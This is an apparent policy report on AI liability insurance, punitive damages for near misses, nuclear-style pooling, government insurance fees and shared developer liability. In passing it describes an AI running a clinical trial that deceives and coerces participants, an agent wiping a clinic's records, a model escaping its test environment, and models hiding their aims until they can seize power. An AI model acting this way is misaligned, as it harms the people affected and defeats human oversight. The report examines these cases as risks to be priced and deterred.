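One proposal is for insurers to tie cover to audits. A standard would list safeguards for AI agents, an independent auditor would check a company against it, and the insurer would use the result to set the premium or, eventually, to refuse cover to companies that failed. The precedent is Underwriters Laboratories, which insurers founded in 1894 to deal with the new dangers of electricity. Some insurers already do part of this. Beazley's underwriters ask applicants how they govern AI before offering cover, and Munich Re itself evaluated an AI tool for screening mortgages before insuring its performance.

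An audit is useful only to the extent that passing it is linked to having fewer accidents. Electrical standards dealt with fairly stable devices, but an AI developer may replace its model every few months. Trout and colleagues therefore recommend repeated testing, premiums based partly on the scores, and partnerships in which the model's developer helps the insurer monitor how policyholders use it. Trout acknowledges that outside checks could turn into box-ticking.

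The frontier developers have found it hardest to buy cover. CSIS cites a *Financial Times* report from October 2025 that OpenAI had insurance of up to $300 million for new AI risks. Both OpenAI and Anthropic have reportedly considered setting up captives, which are insurance companies owned by the businesses they insure. A captive brings in no new money unless it buys cover from someone else. If the developer with $400 million puts $300 million into a captive, the group still has only $400 million to lose. A captive creates little moral hazard, because the owners still bear the loss, but nobody independent checks the developer's precautions.

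### Whether insurers are leaving or arriving

CSIS regards all this as a retreat. It expects exclusions to become normal at the next round of renewals, and warns that many businesses won't adopt AI uses they can't insure. In October 2025, the Geneva Association, a research group funded by insurers, tested generative AI against nine criteria the industry has long used to judge whether it can cover a risk. CSIS reports that generative AI failed three outright, including those concerning the size of the largest possible loss and how much less the insurer knows than its customer.

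When insurers know too little about their customers, careful customers may stop buying. Suppose half of all developers are careful, with expected losses of $3 million each, and the other half are careless, with expected losses of $20 million each. An insurer that can't tell them apart charges everyone $11.5 million. If cover is voluntary, many careful developers will go without, leaving the insurer with the careless ones, whom it has to charge $20 million. Economists call this adverse selection. Insurers may be close to this position with AI. A 2025 survey by an association of Lloyd's insurers, which CSIS quotes, found that insurers often don't know whether a customer uses AI.

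Insurers also know little about typical losses. CSIS mentions a chatbot error that cost Air Canada 812 Canadian dollars and a copyright settlement that cost Anthropic $1.5 billion.

Abraham and Sharkey (2026), in *Insurance and the Law of Artificial Intelligence*, predict that worries about insuring AI liability will turn out to be exaggerated or unwarranted. They note that some existing policies already provide "silent" cover, meaning they cover AI harms without mentioning AI, and that insurers have begun to sell small amounts of explicit AI cover. Cyber insurance started in the same way and is now a $16.6 billion business in the United States alone. They also advise courts and insurers to treat each kind of liability separately, since trouble insuring one kind need not affect cover for bodily injury or property damage.

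A Geneva Association table, reproduced by CSIS, compares 14 kinds of AI risk with eight kinds of business insurance and marks cover as excluded in 90 of the 112 combinations. When the association published the table, ordinary liability policies could still cover bodily injury and physical damage from AI defects. Two of ISO's new forms allow insurers to exclude those losses, so how widely they remain covered depends largely on how many insurers use the forms.

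Lack of demand is unlikely to hold back AI insurance. In the Geneva Association's survey of 600 people who buy insurance for companies, more than 90% wanted cover designed for AI risks, and over two-thirds said they would pay at least 10% more for it. People tend to promise more in surveys than they pay at renewal, but this many interested buyers usually attract sellers.

Abraham and Sharkey are probably right about ordinary losses at deployers, where claims are small enough for insurers to learn from. CSIS has the better argument about frontier developers and about flaws that hit thousands of policyholders at once. But CSIS mainly worries about slowing AI adoption, and a large insurance market would ease that worry without necessarily making anything safer. Abraham expects AI insurance to thrive, though he is also one of the two scholars who questioned whether insurers make good regulators.

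### What Anthropic told investors

Anthropic, a frontier AI developer, warned in its October 2026 IPO filing that the insurance market is limited in both capacity and expertise. Its current policies "may not provide sufficient coverage", according to the filing as quoted in Zeballos-Roig's *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'* (2026). EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026) reports that Anthropic also described possible "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity" from advanced AI without adequate safeguards.

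Companies list every risk their lawyers can think of in this part of a filing, because investors can sue over risks that a company failed to mention. The warning is therefore only modest evidence about how likely a catastrophe is, but it is better evidence about insurance, because it matches what brokers say and the limits on the policies for sale. The mention of expertise matters as much as the mention of capacity, because an insurer with unlimited money that couldn't judge Anthropic's precautions would have to charge the same premium however good they were.

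The copyright settlement shows what happens when insurance does not cover a whole loss. A federal judge in San Francisco approved the $1.5 billion deal in July 2026 (Brittain, 2026, *Judge Approves Anthropic's $1.5 Billion Settlement of Copyright Lawsuit*). CSIS describes Anthropic as paying it from its own balance sheet, although Sellers's account allows that insurers may have paid part. Whatever the split, the uninsured share fell on the company that chose how to collect its training data, which preserved its incentive to avoid harm. Because Anthropic could afford the bill, the gap in its insurance need not reduce what the authors receive.

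A catastrophe would be different because the loss could exceed everything the company owns. Anthropic has reasons for caution that don't depend on insurance. Its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes it as a public benefit corporation, which must weigh its stockholders' financial interests against those of the people its conduct materially affects. But according to EconoTimes, Anthropic tells investors that delaying a model for more safety testing could hurt its competitive position and its relations with customers. If no insurer covers the catastrophe, Anthropic can't get a lower premium for that cover by delaying the model.

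## Proposals for losses too large for any company or insurer

If no insurer covers a catastrophe, a developer has little financial reason to reduce the risk unless somebody else puts a price on it. Legal scholars have proposed four ways of doing this. Courts could add the price to the damages for smaller accidents. Developers could pool their money, as American nuclear plants do. The government could sell the insurance that private insurers don't offer. Or rival developers could pay the damages that a bankrupt developer can't.

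Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a $1 trillion loss. The expected harm is $100 million, so removing the risk is worth up to that much to society. It is worth only $200,000 to a developer with $2 billion in assets, because the developer can't lose more than it has.

### Charging for near misses

Gabriel Weil proposes collecting the money before a catastrophe happens. In *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, he calls for punitive damages for accidents that are small enough to pay for but suggest that the same model could have done far worse. In his example, an AI system running a clinical trial for a risky drug can't find enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives and coerces people into taking part, and some of them fall ill and sue. The developer presumably thought the model was safe to release, but couldn't have been sure that any failure would be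 this mild.

The developer should expect to pay $100 million on average for the risk of catastrophe. If the chance of an accident like the one in the trial is 1 in 100, the court has to add $10 billion to the patients' damages. The table shows how the award changes with that chance, and what a developer with $2 billion can expect to pay, excluding the patients' losses.

| Chance of a payable accident | Added award needed | Developer's expected payment |
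|---|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | $200m | $100m |
| 1 in 10 | $1bn | $100m |
| 1 in 100 | $10bn | $20m |
| 1 in 1,000 | $100bn | $2m |

So the proposal works well if small accidents are common and badly if they are rare. Insurance would extend its reach only up to the limits of available policies. In the AXRP interview *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, Weil puts the largest current policies at around $10 billion, so the award in the third row would use up one of them.

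Weil gives a formula for the award in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

S = N × (CP/CT) × (EP/EA)

Here S is the added award and N is the expected harm that nobody could ever collect for, $100 million in the example. CP is what the victims in this case lost, and CT is the total payable harm that the developer should have expected. If the patients lost $50 million and the accident had a 1 in 100 chance, CT is $500,000. CP divided by CT is 100, so S is 100 times N, or $10 billion.

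Weil also says a court could estimate CT from the harm the model has actually done. Here that would be $50 million, which would cut the award to $100 million. The developer would then expect to pay only $1 million for a $100 million risk. The formula gives the right incentive only if the court uses the expected figure, which is harder to find because it requires estimating the chance of the small accident as well as the large one.

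EP and EA measure how closely small injuries are linked to the catastrophe. If precautions that halve the risk of this injury also halve the risk of catastrophe, EP is 1. If they lower the risk of catastrophe by 10%, EP is 0.2. EA is the average for all payable injuries from the model. The deceived patients would probably get a large award, because a model that deceives people to reach a goal might also do so when much more is at stake. The clinic whose records the retailer's agent wiped by mistake would probably get a much smaller one.

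A jury would choose the numbers after hearing experts from both sides. Weil suggests that the experts rely on tests of the model, some to estimate whether it could cause a particular disaster and others whether it would. The jury would have to judge the risk as it looked when the developer released the model.

He isn't very worried about inaccurate juries, because a developer responds to the award it expects on average. If half of all juries award $5 billion and the other half $15 billion, the average is still $10 billion. But this doesn't hold when the developer can't pay the higher awards. A developer with $10 billion would pay either $5 billion or $10 billion, for an average of $7.5 billion, so random errors would weaken the incentive.

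It's also unclear how often small accidents share causes with large ones. The OpenAI model that escaped from its test environment in July 2026 looks like a near miss. But a terrorist who uses a model to design a virus may succeed at the first attempt, and a model might behave perfectly until it is able to seize power. Weil replies that developers need only expect some near misses for his scheme to work, and that failed attempts to take control are likely enough to count. He concedes that the scheme would do little about dangers that arrive without warning.

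Developers might also learn to prevent the small accidents that serve as warnings. Suppose a developer halves the chance of a small accident without making a catastrophe less likely. Under Weil's formula the award doubles to $20 billion, so in theory the developer gains nothing. But a developer with $2 billion can pay at most $2 billion of either award, so its expected payment falls from $20 million to $10 million, and the public is less likely to get an early warning.

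American law is another obstacle. Punitive damages normally require malice or recklessness, and Weil knows of no precedent for basing them on harm that never happened. An award of $10 billion would be 200 times the patients' losses, far above the ratio that the Supreme Court regards as suspect. Weil thinks legislatures are more likely than courts to make the change, and a statute could set out the rule before the first accident. In February 2026, Harvard College (2026) advertised a talk in which Weil would propose combining these damages with strict liability and compulsory insurance.

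### The nuclear model

American nuclear power has had its own liability scheme since 1957, when Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act to encourage private companies to build reactors. The table combines figures from the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*.

| Layer | Who pays for harm to the public | Most it can pay per accident |
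|---|---|---|
| Private insurance | The insurers of the site where the accident happened | $500 million |
| Industry pool | The owners of all 95 covered reactors, up to $158 million per reactor | About $15 billion |
| Surcharge | The same owners, up to 5% more | About $750 million |
| Anything above that | Whoever Congress decides | No fixed amount |

Reactor owners buy the first layer of insurance in advance, at an average premium of about $1.5 million per site in 2025. They pay into the pool only after an accident that costs more than $500 million. Each owner has to pay at most $24.7 million per reactor per year, so victims could wait more than six years for all the money.

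*Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (Trout, 2024) proposes similar rules for the developers of frontier models. Their liability would be strict and capped, and they would have to buy insurance. Liability would also be exclusive, meaning that the developer alone would pay even if a deployer had contributed to the accident. The rules would apply to "Critical AI Occurrences", events that cause catastrophic losses or easily could have.

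Exclusive liability makes insurance cheaper, because there are fewer lawsuits and only one company needs cover for each accident. But it also removes the deployer's reason to be careful. Trout argues that the developer can usually prevent accidents of this kind at the lowest cost, and that deployers matter less as models become more autonomous. That is probably right when a model escapes from its developer's servers, but it is more doubtful when a power company gives an AI agent control of the electricity grid without a way to switch the agent off.

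A developer's assets already limit what it can lose, so a liability cap set well above those assets would give it more at stake if the law also required insurance up to the cap. Trout doubts that a cap much above $200 billion would lead to more care, though he cites no evidence for that figure. But in the $1 trillion example, a $200 billion cap cuts the expected payment from $100 million to $20 million. A developer whose premium reflected that lower amount would not spend $50 million on a precaution that removed the risk.

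It is also hard to see who would provide $200 billion. Private insurers supply only about 3% of the money available under Price-Anderson, and reactor owners supply the rest. The owners can pay a modest amount for each of 95 reactors, but five frontier developers would each have to pay $40 billion to raise $200 billion. The accident might already have destroyed much of the developers' value, if customers and investors had lost faith in the whole industry.

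Someone would also have to decide which accidents count. Inspectors can measure a release of radiation, but *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) predicts disputes over what qualifies as an "AI incident". Events that "easily could have" caused a catastrophe would be especially hard to identify, for the same reasons as Weil's near misses.

### What Price-Anderson has cost, and whether it made reactors safer

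The nuclear scheme has worked well for small accidents. After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, insurance adjusters gave evacuated families money for living expenses almost immediately. Insurers eventually paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs, of the $140 million then available in the first layer. No American accident has exceeded that layer, so the pool above it remains untested.

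A nuclear disaster could easily do more damage than the liability limit would cover. The Congressional Research Service cites media reports that the 2011 Fukushima accident, which involved three reactors, did more than $90 billion of damage to the public. It calculates that a similar accident in the United States would have a liability limit of about $48 billion.

The cap subsidizes reactor owners by sparing them from insuring against larger accidents, but estimates of the subsidy's size vary widely. In a 2002 article in *Regulation*, the economist Anthony Heyes found only two academic attempts to measure it. Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated it at up to $33 million per reactor per year. Heyes and Catherine Liston-Heyes corrected an error in that work and got a figure about a tenth as large.

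Heyes warned readers not to trust either number, including his own. Both studies used the premiums that insurers charge for small losses to work out a fair price for covering large ones. This assumes that someone at the insurance company knows the true odds of a catastrophe, and Heyes was sure that nobody there does.

The Congressional Budget Office's *Results and Implications of the Analysis* used engineering studies instead and estimated a subsidy of about $600,000 per reactor per year, less than 1% of the cost of nuclear electricity. But its published figures are inconsistent. It expected a $500 billion accident three times every 100 million years, which averages only $15,000 a year. The office said its estimate wasn't precise. If experts disagree this much after decades of studying reactors, a jury or an insurer will struggle to price a catastrophe caused by an AI model.

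Nuclear companies still call the cap a prerequisite for building new reactors, which suggests that it is worth much more to them than the estimated saving of $600,000 a year. They may fear bankruptcy more than the average cost implies, or they may think the official odds of an accident are too low.

Nobody has measured whether the cap made reactors less safe. Heyes reasons that it must weaken the incentive for safety somewhat, although an owner would still lose its plant and its reputation in a serious accident. An AI developer might lose less, because it could withdraw the faulty model and sell an older one. The industry pool doesn't reward safety either, since a careful owner pays the same share per reactor as a careless one.

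Trout thinks insurers have more than made up for this. American Nuclear Insurers, which has a monopoly on the first layer of insurance, sends specialized engineers to inspect plants and shares their recommendations with the owners. A separate mutual insurer, owned by the power companies, requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, which the industry created after Three Mile Island. When one power company ignored the institute's warnings, the institute sent them to the company's board and the federal regulator, and the chief executive lost his job.

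These examples show that insurers and an industry body can have real influence over safety. They don't show how many accidents that influence prevented, because the same plants also had to satisfy a regulator that could shut them down. Trout expects AI insurers to be just as active because they would have to pool their money, and so wouldn't compete by asking fewer questions. But nuclear insurers were inspecting a technology that engineers already understood fairly well, and AI insurers would have much less knowledge to rely on.

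### A government insurer and a survey of experts

Governments often step in when private insurance runs out. The US government helps insurers cover losses from large terrorist attacks, and it once charged nuclear plants a fee in return for promising to cover damages above their private insurance. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (Trout, 2024) proposes a compulsory program of this kind for developers of the largest models. A developer would pay a fee before each training run, and the government would pay for any catastrophe the model caused.

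In the running example, a $100 million fee would make the developer pay for the full expected harm, even if it had only $2 billion in assets. If a $30 million precaution would halve the risk and reduce the fee to $50 million, the developer would save $20 million overall by taking the precaution. The fee would also stop a release that was worth less than $100 million to the developer.

This works only if the fee rises with the risk. Trout points out that the government used to set nuclear fees by multiplying a plant's maximum power output by a fixed rate, which rewarded an owner for building a smaller plant but not for running it more safely. His own proposal could have the same weakness, because he recommends basing the fee on the computing used in training, adjusted for how efficiently the developer uses it. Two developers with equally large models would then pay the same, however careful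 they were, unless the program also estimated each developer's risk separately.

A government agency would estimate how much harm various disasters would do, and experts would estimate the odds in a survey. The experts' answers are hard to check, because neither a model with a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a disaster nor one with a 1 in a million chance is likely to cause one. Trout therefore recommends the Bayesian Truth Serum, a scoring method that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. Each expert answers a question and predicts how the others will answer. The method pays experts more if their answer is more common than the group predicted.

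Suppose a group of experts is asked whether a planned model is dangerous, and they all start out thinking that it is equally likely to be dangerous or safe. If it is dangerous, 60% of them will have seen worrying evidence. If it is safe, 20% will have. An expert who has seen such evidence thinks there is a 75% chance that the model is dangerous, and predicts that half of the group will call it dangerous. An expert who hasn't seen any puts the chance at a third, and predicts that a third of the group will call it dangerous.

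If everyone is honest and the model is dangerous, 60% answer "dangerous", while the average prediction is only about 43%. "Dangerous" then pays well because it is more common than predicted. If the model is safe, only 20% answer "dangerous", against an average prediction of about 37%, so "safe" pays well instead. A worried expert thinks the model is three times as likely to be dangerous as safe, and so expects to earn more by honestly answering "dangerous". An unworried expert expects to earn more by answering "safe".

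Each expert does best by answering honestly only if they expect most of the others to be honest too. Developers have a reason to lie, since a lower estimate of the risk means a lower fee. Trout would have independent experts make up most of the group, and would ignore a developer's own answer when setting its fee. A developer that understated the risk would then lower its competitors' fees but not its own. Developers could still agree to lie for one another, so he also proposes heavy fines for collusion and rewards for whistleblowers.

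Even if this worked perfectly, the survey would reveal what experts believe, and they could all be wrong. Trout acknowledges that the method needs more testing. But it has an advantage over Weil's juries, because it produces a price before anyone gets hurt and gives all developers the same notice.

Trout would spend some of the fees on safety research, using a matching formula called quadratic financing. The government adds up the square roots of all the contributions to a project, squares the result and tops up the project's funding to that amount. A single $4 million contribution from one developer would get no top-up, but contributions of $1 million from each of four developers would be topped up to $16 million.

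This could pay for the research project from the earlier example, which costs $10 million and is worth $5 million to each of four developers. Each would need to give only $625,000. If one dropped out, the total would fall to about $5.6 million and the project would fail, so each has a reason to take part. But a developer could cheat by splitting its money among several organizations it secretly controlled.

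### Making rivals pay

Friedman (2025), in *Shared Residual Liability for Frontier AI Firms*, proposes that if a frontier developer caused a catastrophe and couldn't pay for all the damage, the other frontier developers would have to pay the rest. The proposal is modeled on the state funds that make insurance companies pay the claims of an insurer that has failed.

If an accident did $100 billion of harm and the developer responsible had only $20 billion, four rivals would each pay $20 billion of the rest. With a 1% chance of such an accident, each rival has an expected loss of $200 million from another company's model, which gives it a reason to care about that company's safety.

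Each rival's share would depend on how risky it was. Friedman suggests a formula based on quantities such as computing power, the size of a developer's models and its revenue from AI. These are easy to measure, but they are poor measures of how careful a developer is, so a large developer with excellent safety testing could owe more than a small, reckless one.

He expects developers to share safety tools and inspect one another. In the example, a rival that could halve the chance of an accident by giving away a tool would save $100 million, so it would share the tool if doing so cost less than that. A $150 million inspection with the same effect would be worth $400 million to the four rivals together, but none of them would pay for it alone. So monitoring has the same problem as safety research. The rivals would have to split the cost, and the company they wanted to inspect would have to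 let them in.

This is why Friedman wants developers to make safety agreements, and suggests exempting these from antitrust law to remove any doubt that they are legal. But an agreement that looks like a safety measure can also raise profits. If the developers all agreed to delay their next models by three months, the delay might prevent a serious accident, or it might just let them keep charging high prices for old models. Companies that share liability may also want to keep one another's near misses quiet, because a successful lawsuit against one could cost them all.

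The nuclear industry's history partly supports Friedman's prediction, since reactor owners did begin to police one another. But they did it to protect their shared reputation after Three Mile Island. The first layer of insurance covered that accident, so the owners never had to pay into the pool for it. Power companies also rarely competed for customers at the time, while AI developers compete intensely and would learn a lot from inspecting a rival's unreleased model.

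Both monitoring and collusion therefore seem likely. A narrow exemption for audits and shared safety tools would limit collusion, but it wouldn't cover agreements to slow down together, which may be what developers in a race most need. A regulator could approve such agreements one at a time, but it would have to judge whether each delay would do more good than harm.

Shared liability could also make the developer that causes the harm less careful. Friedman's simplest safeguard is to charge rivals only after that developer has spent everything it has. He worries that this could destroy a company on the verge of an important safety breakthrough, so he considers starting the rivals' payments earlier. In the example, if those payments started at $10 billion, the developer would have $10 billion less to lose.

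The scheme raises the largest loss that victims could collect for, but there is still a limit. Friedman compares Hurricane Katrina, which did about $125 billion of damage, with the coronavirus pandemic, which cost the United States an estimated $16 trillion. Together, the technology giants could probably pay for the first but not the second. When a commenter on *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk* suggested making several parties jointly liable, Weil replied that this would raise the largest payable loss less than tenfold.

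### Direct safety rules

A government could also tell developers what to do. Shavell's 1984 article, *Liability for Harm versus Regulation of Safety*, compared this approach with making companies pay for accidents. Liability works better if companies know much more than regulators about the risks and how to reduce them. It is also cheaper to run when accidents are rare, because courts act only after someone is hurt. Rules work better if companies couldn't pay for the harm or would probably escape a lawsuit.

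These considerations conflict for an AI catastrophe. No developer could pay for a $1 trillion loss, which favors rules. But good rules are hard to write, because developers know far more than the government about their own models, and even they don't know how to make a highly capable model reliably safe. A rule requiring a month of extra testing binds a poor developer as much as a rich one, but it achieves nothing if regulators choose the wrong tests. Friedman adds that rules can go out of date quickly. For example, a rule that applies only to models above a certain size would miss smaller models that become dangerous.

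Weil rejects the view that tort law should merely fill gaps until regulation arrives. He argues that regulators have the harder job because they must know both how large a risk is and what to do about it, while a court only has to estimate the risk. This is true of complicated rules, but some rules require less information than a court needs to set damages. If a test costs $5 million and might reveal a flaw that could cause a $1 trillion loss, it is worth requiring if it lowers the chance of that loss by more than 1 in 200,000. A regulator can be fairly confident that it does without knowing whether the overall risk is 1 in 100 or 1 in 10,000.

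The four proposals would still require some regulation. Heyes notes that a liability cap like the one in the Price-Anderson Act leaves the regulator to prevent the largest accidents, and he is skeptical that regulators can be relied on. Trout's insurance program needs an agency to run the survey and collect the fees. Trout says that neither of his schemes can fully replace regulation, and he hopes their risk estimates will lead to better rules.

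Weil suggests a way to combine the two. A regulator would decide how much liability insurance a model needs, rather than whether to approve it, and the developer could release the model if an insurer would sell that much cover at an affordable price. This makes good use of insurers when the possible loss is a few billion dollars, but no policy covers a $1 trillion loss, so requiring one would amount to a ban.

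### Human extinction

The prospect of paying damages afterwards can't deter a developer from risking human extinction, because rival developers, insurers and courts would be gone too, and nobody would be left to pay or be paid. Trout points out that governments would also be judgment-proof. The developer's owners have a powerful reason for caution, since they would lose their lives as well as their money, but as Weil says, their loss would be tiny compared with everyone else's.

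A charge can account for extinction only if someone collects it beforehand, as with Trout's fee or Weil's damages for near misses. Suppose a model has a one in a million chance of killing all eight billion people alive. American regulators value a life at roughly $10 million when they weigh the costs of safety rules. At that value, the deaths would be a loss of $80 quadrillion, so the expected harm would be $80 billion, even without counting future generations.

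Trout's fee would then be $80 billion. Weil's award, after a near miss that had a 1 in 100 chance of happening, would be $8 trillion, which no company could pay. Weil imagines a developer with a 50% chance of making $100 billion from a release, an expected gain of $50 billion. The developer would cancel the release if it faced an $80 billion fee. If the experts had put the risk at one in ten million instead, the fee would be $8 billion and the release would go ahead.
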